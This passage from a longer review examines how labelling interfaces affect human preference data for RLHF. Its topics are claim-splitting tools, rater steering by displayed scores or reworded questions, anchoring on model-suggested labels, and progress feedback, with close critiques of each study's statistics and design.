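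They had expected this result partly because of a simulation. GPT-4o scored either whole answers or separate claims, and a formula turned the scores into choices with some randomness. Splitting answers helped most when the choices were very random. But the formula in the paper adds up the claim scores, although the text calls the result an average. An answer with ten claims could then score up to 10, while a whole answer could score no more than 1. Larger scores produce larger gaps between answers, which make the simulated choices less random, so splitting could have seemed to help even if the claim scores contained no better information.

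A bigger weakness of the human experiment is that it used only ten pairs of answers. If DxHF had produced a 47-point gain on one pair and none on the other nine, the average gain would have been the same. Testing more people on these pairs would not show whether the result holds for other questions.

Shi and colleagues also tested which features mattered by having 36 other people use the full interface, a version without links, and a version without the grey shading. Accuracy was 66.7%, 65.7% and 63% respectively. Each person made three choices with each version, so these percentages correspond to about 72, 71 and 68 correct choices out of 108. The differences are far too small to show that either feature improves accuracy, though people rated the full version the most useful. No version had the links and shading without the split claims, so the study can't show how much of the benefit came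 from the splitting.

### What counted as the correct answer

The "correct" answers came from choices Anthropic's crowdworkers had made for Bai and colleagues. Shi and colleagues call these the "most popular votes", but de Langis and colleagues point out that each item in the dataset had only one annotator. An answer therefore counted as correct if it matched one person's earlier choice.

That person's choice carried some authority because they had usually written the question and knew what kind of help they wanted. But other people often disagree with these choices. The new raters recruited by de Langis and colleagues matched them 59% of the time, and Anthropic's own researchers matched them 63% of the time. The 61.6% on the plain screen is about what one would expect from any reasonable group of readers.

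A person may choose differently when repeating a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated side-by-side comparisons of AI answers after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. A single choice is therefore an unreliable standard for judging anyone else's accuracy.

Random errors in the standard would make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose the original choices were right 80% of the time and the new raters' mistakes were unrelated to the errors in those choices. People who were right 69.3% of the time would match the original choices in 61.6% of cases (0.8 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 0.307). A match rate of 66.3% would mean a true accuracy of about 77%, so the real gain would be nearly 8 points instead of 4.7. But with only ten pairs, such errors may not average out. Two of the ten original choices would probably be wrong, and an interface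 that helped people spot those errors would lower their match rate.

The standard is independent of DxHF in that Anthropic collected the choices years before DxHF existed, but the crowdworkers made them on a plain side-by-side screen much like the one DxHF was compared with. If plain text leads people to reward a confident tone, for example, the original choices would reflect that preference too. This would tend to favour the plain screen, which makes DxHF's better score somewhat more impressive. The score still shows only that DxHF brought people closer to the original crowdworkers' choices, not that those choices were good.

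The researchers also removed answers shorter than five sentences, pairs of answers whose lengths differed by more than 30 words, and questions that needed specialist knowledge. Keeping the lengths similar makes it less likely that people were choosing the longer answer because of its length. But because specialist questions were excluded, the results may not apply to technical questions, where help with comparison could be most valuable.

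### What splitting can lose

A list of claims shows little of how an answer reads. Shi and colleagues accept that DxHF is poorly suited to judging tone, style or coherence, and one participant warned that people might analyse the claims without forming an overall impression of the text. The researchers respond that the claims stay in their original order unless the rater sorts them, and that the full text is always available. This works only if people read the full text, and the paper doesn't report how often they did.

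Splitting can also remove the connections between statements. In one example from the researchers' instructions to GPT-4o, a sentence beginning "That's why the driver needs to be paying attention" becomes the claim "driver needs to be paying attention", which no longer shows that a reason came before it.

Sometimes the problem with an answer is a combination of claims. In the houseplant example, covering a plant with a plastic bag can be good advice, and so can leaving it on a sunny windowsill, but doing both could overheat the plant. DxHF would show the two claims separately, without a link, because it links only claims from different answers.

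A list of an answer's claims also doesn't show what the answer left out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, found that when completeness mattered, language models judged answers less accurately by splitting them into claims than by judging them as a whole. On one of the datasets, it worked much better to split a reference answer instead and check whether the answer being judged covered each of its claims. DxHF similarly shows when a claim in one answer has no counterpart in the other, but it can't show what both answers missed.

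Splitting an answer into claims can also change what it says. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes how a model might correct a wrong date of birth while extracting a claim, which would hide the original error. Shi and colleagues tried to make GPT-4o use only words from the original text. They say it occasionally changed some words, but that this did not significantly affect the main comparison. They give no error rate.

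Such mistakes seem to be rare in other systems. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the original, 13 were hard to understand without the surrounding text, and the model missed three others. People may still disagree about where one claim ends and the next begins. In *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (2025), both people and language models split German administrative documents in very different ways, even after the researchers repeatedly revised their guidelines. If a model splits one answer more finely than the other, that answer could seem to contain more information.

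The interface may also change what raters care about. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), people who had checked answers for a list of specific errors gave overall ratings that matched those errors more closely than other people's ratings did. Showing raters a screen full of factual claims might similarly lead them to weigh facts more heavily than kindness. Shi and colleagues considered whether DxHF might introduce this kind of bias, and again relied on faithful claims and access to the original text to limit it.

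Splitting up the judgement as well as the text may be even riskier. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers assessed legal documents that a language model had written to three levels of quality. These intended levels gave the researchers a standard independent of either method of judging. When lawyers compared two whole documents, they preferred the one intended to be better 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents against detailed checklists, the one intended to be better scored higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. A comparison typically took 1.9 minutes and a checklist 4.7. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual checklist items, the better and worse documents earned the same points.

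Part of the advantage of whole comparisons came from length, since the better documents were usually longer. Yang and colleagues also tested pairs in which they had made the better document the shorter one, and estimated that about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length, though longer legal work may be more thorough. DxHF avoids the main risk of checklists by leaving the final choice to the rater, who can decide that one bad claim outweighs five good ones.

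Raters can also do the splitting themselves. In the interface for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people highlight passages they like or dislike in two side-by-side answers, give a reason for each, and then choose between the answers. They can mark a rude sentence as easily as a false one, and no model rewrites the text before they see it. But they have to find the differences between the answers without help, a task DxHF was meant to make easier.

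## Showing raters a score and rewording the question

An interface can change people's choices without changing the outputs, for example by showing a number beside each output or asking a different question about them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried both, along with a short training course, in experiments released in 2025 and published in a journal in 2026. They wanted to sway people towards answers that fit the assumptions already built into the learning software.

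### The delivery task

Participants compared short paths taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Each move subtracted 1 point, or 2 points on brick. A coin added 1 point and a roadblock subtracted 1. Reaching the destination added 50 points and hitting a sheep subtracted 50, and either one ended the trip. Most clips showed three moves.

Participants learned these rules by driving the vehicle around practice maps. They then chose between pairs of paths, and the learning software had to work out the points from their choices alone. Because the researchers had set the points themselves, they could check how well the software did, which they couldn't have done if people had been judging by private tastes.

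### Partial return and regret

Partial return is the reward collected during the clip. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible behaviour. When nothing in the task happens by chance, the formula is:

regret = value of start − (reward collected + value of end)

The value of a position is the total that a perfect driver would collect from there onwards. Take two invented paths that share a starting position worth 10 points:

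| Path | Reward collected | Value of end | Best total still possible | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

Path A has more points so far, but path B leaves the vehicle in a much better position. If the usual preference formula uses partial return as the score, A leads by 2 and the chance that a person prefers A is 88%. If it uses regret, where lower is better, A's score is 3 higher and the chance falls to about 5%.

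Now suppose a person sensibly picks B, but the software assumes the choice was based on partial return. The software will wrongly infer that B's moves earned more than A's, and might learn that coins are bad.

Most RLHF systems assume that people choose by partial return, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that regret predicted real people's choices better. Regret is harder to use because the software has to keep recalculating the best possible behaviour as its estimate of the points changes. A developer might therefore want to keep the simpler assumption and get people to answer in line with it.

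The distinction barely matters when people judge a single chatbot reply, since there is only one step to judge, but it could matter for whole conversations. A tutoring program that gives away the answer in its second message has been more helpful up to that point than one that asks a good question, but the student may learn less by the end.

### Three ways to influence the answers

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return on the screen, labelled "score". Another 43 saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", along with the two totals used to calculate it. A control group of 42 saw no numbers while judging, although everyone had encountered both measures during practice. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?", and the researchers did not tell anyone to use the numbers.

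In the second experiment, each group had ten people, and none of them saw numbers during the main task. Instead, two groups each learned a rule for judging, one based on partial return and the other on regret. They practised calculating the measure, studied a worked example, and judged 12 practice pairs with feedback on whether they had chosen correctly. The researchers also ruled out other ways of judging. For instance, they told people learning partial return not to pick a path because the van looked likely to score more later.

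The trained groups also answered a different question from the control group. One chose the path with the highest "score so far" and the other chose the path with the highest "biggest possible final score", while the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore tested the training and the reworded question together.

The third experiment changed only the question and had nine people in each group. The control group again saw "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked another group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements based on partial return. They asked the last group "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements based on regret. They had chosen both new wordings by voting on their own suggestions.

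The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule that the researchers were steering them towards.

| Method | Target rule | Control group | Steered group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed number | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Displayed number | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| New question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
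| New question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

Showing raters a number had a large effect, but the groups did not judge the same pairs. The researchers collected this data in two rounds, and in every second-round pair one vehicle had reached the destination or hit a sheep. Second-round pairs made up about 46% of the data from people who saw the score and 41% from those who saw regret, but only 21% from the control group. Many of these pairs probably had an obvious winner, so if the table's percentages combine both rounds, as they appear to, some of the gain may have come from easier pairs.

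The other two experiments gave every group the same 500 pairs, which avoided this problem. Training raised the match for both rules. The new question raised it only for partial return, by about 10 percentage points. For regret the match fell slightly, although the summary table lists a small rise. People already followed regret about 70% of the time with the neutral question, so there was less room for improvement.

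The statistical tests in these experiments compared hundreds of individual answers from only nine or ten people per group. One person with an unusual way of judging could affect 50 answers, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the question experiment, either for failing a test on the rules or for preferring a path that hit a sheep. The results describe people who understood the task well, which may not be true of every crowdworker.

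### A question with an unexpected effect

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the question experiment on a map with tunnels, each of which sent the vehicle to a random tunnel exit. Entering a tunnel was a good decision when the destination was far away, but the vehicle could still come out somewhere bad. They therefore added a third rule, change in expected return, which counts the points collected and how much better or worse the vehicle's final position is than its starting one. Regret measures only the quality of the decisions. If entering a tunnel is the best move and the vehicle comes out somewhere bad, its regret is zero but its expected return goes down.

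To encourage people to judge by expected return, the researchers asked one group of ten "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The match with that rule rose only from 67.8% to 69.4%, which could easily be chance. But by the researchers' main measure (how well each rule's probabilities fitted people's answers), this question moved people significantly closer to regret. The question about decision-making, which was meant to move people toward regret, had no significant effect. Its match rate fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, although the main measure improved slightly.

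Four experts in preference learning thought carefully about these questions but could not reliably predict their effects. A developer who rewrites a question should therefore try the new wording on a small group before using it to collect a large dataset.

### Whether the software learned more

The researchers used each group's answers to learn a reward function, which estimates how many points each kind of move was worth. They calculated the best way to drive under that estimate and scored the result using the true points, from 0 for random driving to 1 for perfect driving. Scores above 0.9 counted as near-optimal. They repeated this on many random portions of the data and compared the groups' success rates by looking at the curves, without a significance test.

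Displaying either number led to near-optimal driving more often than in the control group, as did training people to use regret. Training people to use partial return led to poor driving when the software assumed partial return, even though their answers fitted that assumption much better. This contradicts the paper's conclusion that all the training improved the learned reward functions.

The likely cause is that choices based on partial return can't reveal an error that is the same for every move when the paths are equally long. Suppose the software overestimates every move by 3 points, so that an ordinary move seems to earn 2 points instead of costing 1. Two three-move paths would each gain 9 points, so the difference between them would stay the same and the software would predict people's choices just as well as before. But under these mistaken scores, the best plan is to drive around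 forever and never deliver anything.

Pairs in which one trip ends early can expose this mistake, because a two-move path gains 6 points while a three-move path gains 9. Only 72 of the 500 pairs included a trip that ended early, and the researchers suspected that the data had too few pairs of the right kind. When they added 50 artificial answers about pairs in which one vehicle reached the destination early, partial return produced near-optimal driving more often for every group.

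Regret does not have this problem. If every move earned points, driving to the destination would be a serious mistake because it would give up an endless supply of points, and people's choices would quickly show otherwise. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proves that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to recover a reward function equivalent to the true one, and that unlimited answers based on partial return are not always enough.

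People's answers can therefore fit the software's assumptions exactly and still provide too little information. Conversely, the question about decision-making led to better learned reward functions on the original map, even though people's answers matched regret no better than the control group's. This may have been luck, since each group had only nine people, or the answers may have improved in a way the match rate doesn't measure. In either case, the finished system still needs to be tested, even when the match rate is high.

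### Training that did not carry over

Training people to judge a task is of limited use if the developer must already know how many points everything in it is worth. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained people on the delivery task and then had them judge a different one, in which a spaceship travelled to Earth. Most moves now subtracted 5 points, or 15 in an asteroid field, and a gold nugget added 3. Each group again had ten people.

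After training in partial return, people's choices matched the rule 86.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% in the control group. After training in regret, the match rate was 72.6%, about the same as the control group's 72.9%. The learned reward functions improved in both cases, which is another sign that the match rate does not capture the full effect of training.

The researchers attribute the failure to fatigue, and suggest that learning to calculate regret and then a second set of rules placed too high a cognitive load on people. In a survey afterwards, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7 and their ability to work out the required number at 4.6, compared with 1.2 and 6.0 in the partial-return group. Both differences were statistically significant, and neither had appeared when people judged the same task they had trained on.

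The survey is good evidence that regret was harder to use, but weaker evidence of fatigue. A rating of 2.4 is still close to "very easy", and the survey did not measure whether people's judgements got worse as they went on. Comparing their first ten answers with their last ten would have been a more direct test. Perhaps people struggled to work out the best route under unfamiliar rules, and would have struggled just as much when rested. The researchers also point out that the control group already followed regret fairly closely, which left less room for training to help.

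They suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition next time, without calculating it. This seems sensible, since untrained people already do something similar. It might also be cheaper, because people not trained in a rule finished the original study in roughly 15 minutes instead of 30, judging by the pay rates.

### Preferences and their expression

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change only how people turn their underlying values into choices, not the values themselves. In this task, the values are the points, and someone who knows that a coin is worth 1 point still knows it after answering a question about decision-making.

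Their results partly support this claim. People who trained in partial return gave answers that fitted regret worse than the control group's did. If the training had only taught them the points more thoroughly, their answers should have fitted both rules better, so it seems to have changed how they judged.

The evidence on regret training is less clear. People trained in regret gave answers that fitted both rules better than the control group's, so some of the effect may have come from a better grasp of the task. Only one of the 11 people in the regret group failed the researchers' checks, compared with nine of 19 in each of the other two groups. These numbers are small, but they are consistent with the idea that thinking about the best possible route helped people understand the task.

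The researchers also asked people how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 for regret and 4.2 for partial return, so many people in the partial-return group apparently followed a rule they only partly agreed with. This supports the claim that they kept their own opinions after the training, and it means their recorded choices were a poor guide to those opinions. Asking which path has the highest score so far is more like setting an arithmetic problem than asking for a preference, and a developer who stored the answers as "human preferences" would be mislabelling them.

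The experiments could not have shown whether people's own values changed, because people were judging by points the researchers had given them. A better test would show people a score for a while, then remove it and ask a neutral question about new pairs. If their answers still differed from those of people who had never seen a score, the score would have affected their answers even after it was removed.

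Outside a game, there may be no fixed set of values to protect. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often construct preferences on the spot from cues around them. Suppose a rater has no settled view on whether a chatbot should comfort a grieving user or offer practical advice. A question about "immediate outcomes" may lead the rater to prefer comfort, in which case the interface has helped create the preference it records. The distinction between a preference and its expression is most convincing when people already know what they want.

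### When influence improves the data

Influencing raters makes sense when the original question is ambiguous and they accept the clarification. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves unclear whether raters should consider what might happen after the clip ends. If half of them consider it and half don't, no single rule will fit their combined answers. Asking everyone about decision-making instead could reduce this confusion. Raters trained in regret mostly agreed that regret was the right way to judge.

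An interface can also correct raters' mistaken beliefs without telling them what to like, for example by telling them how well the agent drives. Regret assumes perfect driving after the clip ends, but an agent that is still learning may drive badly. A narrow road along a cliff might be the best route for an expert and a terrible one for a beginner. In simulations for *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, training often went worse when the people giving preferences assumed that the agent would act perfectly.

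Displaying a score is riskier. In the delivery experiment, the scores came from the true points, but a developer who had those would not need raters. In practice, the score would have to come from a rough guess or from a reward model trained on earlier answers. This raises much the same problem as showing people a suggested answer. If the reward model overrates long replies, raters who rely on its scores will choose long replies too, and the next reward model will learn the same mistake from what looks like new human evidence.

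*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot-learning study in which five volunteers compared clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window. Each clip's total reward was displayed above it as a score, which the researchers meant as a tiebreaker for difficult pairs. In comparisons like one illustrated in the paper, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower score, because a movement can score well and still look clumsy or indirect.

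The volunteers did not always follow the score, but the study had no comparison group that rated clips without it, so it's not possible to tell how often the score influenced them. Cao and colleagues also asked the volunteers to avoid ties. A volunteer who saw no difference between two clips therefore had good reason to choose the one with the higher score, and the software would have recorded that choice as a human preference. Accepting more ties would have left fewer answers to learn from, but a larger share would have reflected the volunteers' own judgment.

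## Showing raters a model's suggested answer

Many labelling tools fill in a model's guess as the answer, so the rater only has to confirm or correct it. For example, a screen might open with reply B already selected, or with an online comment already marked "not abusive".

Developers use pre-filled labels because checking an answer should be quicker than working one out, and because the rater may catch some of the model's mistakes. The main worry is anchoring, in which ratings shift toward a value already on the screen. Someone who would have given a reply 50 out of 100 on an empty scale might give it 65 if the slider starts at 80.

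People may also accept a suggestion because that takes the fewest clicks, or because they trust the model more than themselves. Accepting is sensible when the model is usually right and the rater doesn't know the answer, so a high acceptance rate is not a bad sign in itself. The important measure is how often people accept wrong suggestions.

### What a checker can add

Suppose a model labels 100 items and gets 80 right. A rater who catches and fixes half of the 20 errors, and leaves every correct label alone, brings the total to 90. Real raters also overturn some correct labels, so the full calculation is:

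accuracy = a(1 − o) + (1 − a)c

Here a is the share of suggestions that are correct, o is the share of correct suggestions that the rater overturns, and c is the share of errors that the rater fixes. If the rater overturns 5% of the correct suggestions, four correct labels are lost and accuracy is 86%.

The same rater, who improved the weaker model's labels, would make the labels worse for a model that is right 95% of the time. Out of 100 answers, fixing half of the five errors gains 2.5 correct labels, but overturning 5% of the 95 correct answers loses 4.75, so accuracy falls to about 93%.

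### Checking figures in emissions reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how people handle suggestions when there is a correct answer. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Above each table was a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and people had to decide whether it was correct. (A scope is a category of emissions, such as those from purchased electricity.)

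The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, without using AI, so that they could control the errors. They modelled these errors on mistakes that language models had made with similar tables. Experts had already worked out the correct values.

The experiment varied three things. Some participants had to enter the correct value when they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to reject it. Each participant's first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong, to see whether first impressions lasted. Half of the participants could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%. Everyone then saw the same seven suggestions, four of them wrong, and the researchers measured performance on only these seven.

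Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions made a meaningful difference. The bonus was small, and most people had no chance of winning it. People who didn't notice when the first three suggestions were wrong had no reason to think less of the AI.

People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of those where the value came from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. If a model rarely makes simple mistakes, most of its remaining errors may therefore be the kind people are worst at finding.

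### The extra work of rejecting a suggestion

Accepting a suggestion always took one click. In one version of the task, raters who rejected a suggestion had to find the correct value in the table and type it in. Survey researchers have long known that people avoid answers that lead to follow-up questions, so Beck and colleagues expected this version to produce fewer rejections.

It did, and people missed more of the AI's errors. But they overturned fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66% (p = 0.028). Accuracy was about the same in both versions after adjusting for people's age, attitudes to AI and other characteristics.

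In the abstract of the 2026 *Harvard Data Science Review* version, Beck and colleagues report that people accepted more wrong suggestions, but they don't mention that people also overturned fewer correct ones. Some people probably accepted suggestions to save effort. Others may have looked for the correct value and found that the AI had given it.

Requiring a correction might be worthwhile with a better model, despite the extra work. In the experiment, wrong suggestions outnumbered correct ones by four to three. If 80% of suggestions were correct, a one-point drop in the rate at which raters overturn correct suggestions would raise accuracy four times as much as a one-point drop in the rate at which they miss errors. Requiring a correction would then raise accuracy by more than two percentage points, if people behaved as they did in the experiment.

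However, missing an error in the model's suggestion may do more harm than overturning a correct one. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's own errors were fairly random, while errors in pre-filled data followed more of a pattern. A new model trained on the data can learn that pattern, as it can with misleading scores on the screen.

The researchers propose having one group judge the model's suggestions and another correct the ones the first group rejects, so that rejecting a suggestion is as easy as accepting it. The first group would probably reject more correct suggestions, but the second might notice these mistakes while looking for the right value.

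The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how accurate people would have been alone or how strongly the suggestions anchored them.

### Attitudes to AI

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Their attitudes predicted accuracy better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People with a more negative view of AI rejected more suggestions, including more correct ones, but they were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors.

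The mix of suggestions favoured these sceptics. Rejecting all seven without looking would have scored 57%, and accepting all seven would have scored 43%. If the model were right 95% of the time, the sceptics' habit of overturning correct suggestions would lower their scores far more, and they might do worse than the enthusiasts.

Raters who are enthusiastic about AI miss more errors. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers probably like AI more than most people do, and so may overlook mistakes when they check their own systems. A developer could measure raters' attitudes in advance and recruit people with a range of views.

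### Suggestions for subjective labels

Many rating tasks give raters no table to check against. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) studied one such task, in which 410 crowdworkers labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. The main set contained 200 quotes from New Yorkers talking about COVID-19, and workers could choose from 20 labels such as "Family & Friends" or "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each quote.

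One group saw no suggestions. Three other groups saw labels chosen by GPT-4, which were presented to one group as "Suggested tags", to another as "Suggested tags from AI", and to the third as highlighted options in the form. The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with suggestions from Meta's Llama 3.1 and with conversations from Boston.

GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. People took 54 seconds per quote without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them. Only the assisted groups had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some of the difference.

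People who saw suggestions for the New York quotes felt more confident and thought they understood the task better. They failed simple test questions about as often as everyone else, so they had not stopped paying attention. But the researchers had picked test questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so the results couldn't show whether people were thinking less about the difficult quotes.

Without seeing GPT-4's suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of the labels it had picked. With the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were presented. The label "Basing decisions on data" applied to four of the 200 quotes in the group without suggestions, and to 19 when suggestions were listed as text. A health department planning a vaccine campaign might reach quite different conclusions about what persuades people, depending on which set of labels it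 used.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better, because they influenced the labels it was scored against. Schroeder and colleagues scored its labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model gives wrong labels or misses right ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels from people working alone and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when it was scored against labels from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

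The assisted labels weren't necessarily worse. With 20 labels to consider, people working alone probably overlooked some that applied. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled what texts reveal about their speakers, a language model found examples that people had missed, including a complaint in Italian that a dish didn't look vegetarian. Schroeder and colleagues had no independent standard to compare the labels against, so they could show that the suggestions changed people's answers but not whether the new answers were better.

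### Why agreement can rise without accuracy

Showing raters the same suggested answer can by itself raise agreement between them, which developers often treat as a sign of quality. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, the share of GPT-4's labels that all five workers chose was 8% when the workers hadn't seen the labels and 38% when the form had highlighted them.

The model that is right 80% of the time shows how this happens. This example assumes that each item has two possible answers, that raters never overturn a correct suggestion, and that each rater catches errors independently of the others. The first row of the table shows raters who work alone and make independent mistakes.

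| How raters work | Accuracy of each rater | How often two raters agree | How often two raters are both wrong | Accuracy of a majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions | 90% | 82% | 1% | 97% |
| With suggestions, catching half the errors | 90% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| With suggestions, catching a quarter of the errors | 85% | 92.5% | 11% | 83% |
| Accepting every suggestion | 80% | 100% | 20% | 80% |

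Raters in the first two rows are equally accurate, but those who see suggestions agree more often because their mistakes all fall on the same 20 items. As these raters become less careful, their accuracy falls while their agreement rises. Taking the majority answer of three raters doesn't correct mistakes that the model has led all of them to make.

A second model may not solve the problem. Schroeder and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with people working alone. *JABER* (2026) describes a similar risk in pairwise comparisons, where a rater wrongly prefers the longer answer and later checks confirm the choice because they share the same bias. Its proposed method estimates whether a label is correct and whether the checks share a bias, then chooses the next check to help distinguish between these two explanations.

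### When suggestions help

Raters who see suggested answers can remain accurate when the suggestions are good and the task has clear rules. In *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (Mikulová, Straka and colleagues, 2023), four people marked the grammar of Czech sentences, either from scratch or by correcting the output of software that was about 91% accurate on similar text. They reached 94.5% accuracy when correcting and 94.3% from scratch, and correcting was faster.

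Suggestions can also help when the model is more accurate than the person. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant was more accurate than unassisted people on every legal requirement they checked. People who saw its recommendations caught most of its mistakes, and they gained more from its correct advice than they lost from its errors.

Cases where the model has low confidence are harder. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 such items. Seeing the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be due to chance, and people adopted its wrong answer more than half the time.

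A developer could show the rater the model's evidence without its verdict. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with people checking facts in AI-written sentences. They compared ten kinds of help on sentences their fact-checking model was unsure about. Showing the model's label, explanation and confidence led people to rely on it too much. Showing only search results and quotations helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong.

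The researchers then used the model's labels where it was confident and people's labels everywhere else. The combined labels were 89.3% accurate when people worked alone and 91.3% accurate when they had the evidence, compared with 87.7% for the model by itself. But as people became better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of help that pushed them towards an answer made them less accurate. A developer would therefore need to retest the interface once raters have had some practice.

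Another option, which *WhoSaidIt* used to avoid anchoring, is to hide the suggestion until the rater has given a first answer. The rater can still correct an oversight, and the developer has a record of what the rater thought before seeing the model's answer. But the rater has to do the whole task first, which loses most of the time that pre-filled labels can save. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two people labelling emotions in short texts took about 50% longer without a model's labels than with them.

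A cheaper compromise is to hide the suggestions on a random sample of items. If a label appears five times as often when raters see the model's answers, the developer will at least know to investigate.

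## Progress displays for raters

An interface can tell raters about their progress as well as about the items they are judging. Progress could mean how much of the job they have finished, how well they have been judging, or how much the AI system has improved. In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Bai and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people who had just compared 36 pairs of videos of a robot arm moving cans. Some had expected to hear about all three kinds of progress. The job took only about 15 minutes, but many kept asking how many pairs were left, and one called it "incredibly tedious".

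Raters can see the system improve only if it learns while they work, as it does with trainers. But in any labelling job, a developer can show raters how much they have done and how consistent they have been.

### How FARPLS works

FARPLS is an interface for comparing two videos of a robot arm picking up a can and putting it in a bin. Lyu and colleagues added features to the two-video screen that Christiano and colleagues had used, to solve problems that came up in the interviews. For example, one participant had marked the robot down for knocking a can over until he saw that it could still pick the can up, and another had missed a small collision.

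FARPLS orders the pairs to help raters settle on their standards early. The software measures 11 features of each movement, such as smoothness and path length, and groups similar movements. It begins with pairs from groups the rater hasn't seen yet. Once the rater has seen every group, it picks from the pairs with the fewest labels, taking into account how different the two movements are, how familiar that combination is to the rater, and how much other people have disagreed about the pair.

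Buttons under the videos replay important moments, such as a collision or the release of the can. A chart shows the most unusual feature of each movement, the one furthest from its average relative to how much it normally varies. For example, if a movement takes slightly longer than usual but follows a far longer path, the chart shows the path length.

FARPLS checks raters' consistency by repeating one earlier pair after the first 15 new pairs and then after every ten more. If the rater gives the same answer, a message praises them for being "careful and thorough". If not, the message begins "Feeling tired?" and suggests taking a break if necessary and staying attentive.

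A row of ten steps at the bottom of the screen shows how much of the job is done. The rater advances one step just before each repeated pair. The display doesn't show the number of pairs, because the researchers thought a large number might overwhelm people.

### The experiment with 42 people

In the main experiment in *FARPLS*, 21 people used this interface and 21 used a plain screen with two videos and the same ten steps. The plain version chose pairs at random and gave no messages about consistency. Everyone compared 105 different pairs and ten repeated ones, all drawn from 30 movements, then answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

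| Measure | Plain screen | FARPLS | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer on repeated pairs | 79% | 89% | 0.005 |
| Labelling time | 22.5 min | 31.3 min | 0.002 |
| Mental effort | 3.28 | 3.00 | 0.44 |
| Confidence in their answers | 4.81 | 5.29 | 0.20 |
| Ease of forming criteria | 4.67 | 5.62 | 0.02 |
| Boredom | 4.95 | 4.19 | 0.04 |
| Encouragement received | 3.62 | 4.57 | 0.04 |
| Feedback received on performance | 2.95 | 4.81 | 0.002 |
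| How rewarding the work felt | 3.48 | 4.71 | 0.01 |

People using FARPLS gave the same answer on about one more of the ten repeated pairs, and spent about 16 seconds on each pair instead of 12.

The evidence on boredom and encouragement is weaker than it looks. Both p-values come from one-sided tests, which can detect a difference only in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would give p-values of about 0.08. Lyu and colleagues write that they ran one-sided tests only where a two-sided test had already found a significant difference, so apparently they should not have run them on these two measures. The difference in feedback received mostly confirms that people noticed the messages, since the other group got none.

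The researchers also conclude that the extra features did not affect cognitive load. Average load was slightly lower with FARPLS, but with 21 people per group, the results are compatible with a change between a fall of about 1.2 points and a rise of about 0.7. A moderate increase in mental effort could easily have gone unnoticed.

None of the pairs had a correct answer, and there was too little data to test a reward model trained on the labels. The experiment therefore can't show whether the more consistent answers were better for training a robot.

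### What could have made people more consistent

Both groups had the ten-step display, so it can't explain any of these differences, and the experiment provides no evidence on whether it helped. The groups differed in the order of the pairs, the highlighted details and the messages about consistency, and the researchers changed all three together.

The highlighted details may have given people a rule for deciding difficult pairs. One participant said he would turn to features like power use when the movements were equal on the things he cared about more. He could reach the same answer twice by looking at the same chart, even if he had no real preference. On the plain screen, 18 of the 21 people had not considered power use, which can't be seen in a video.

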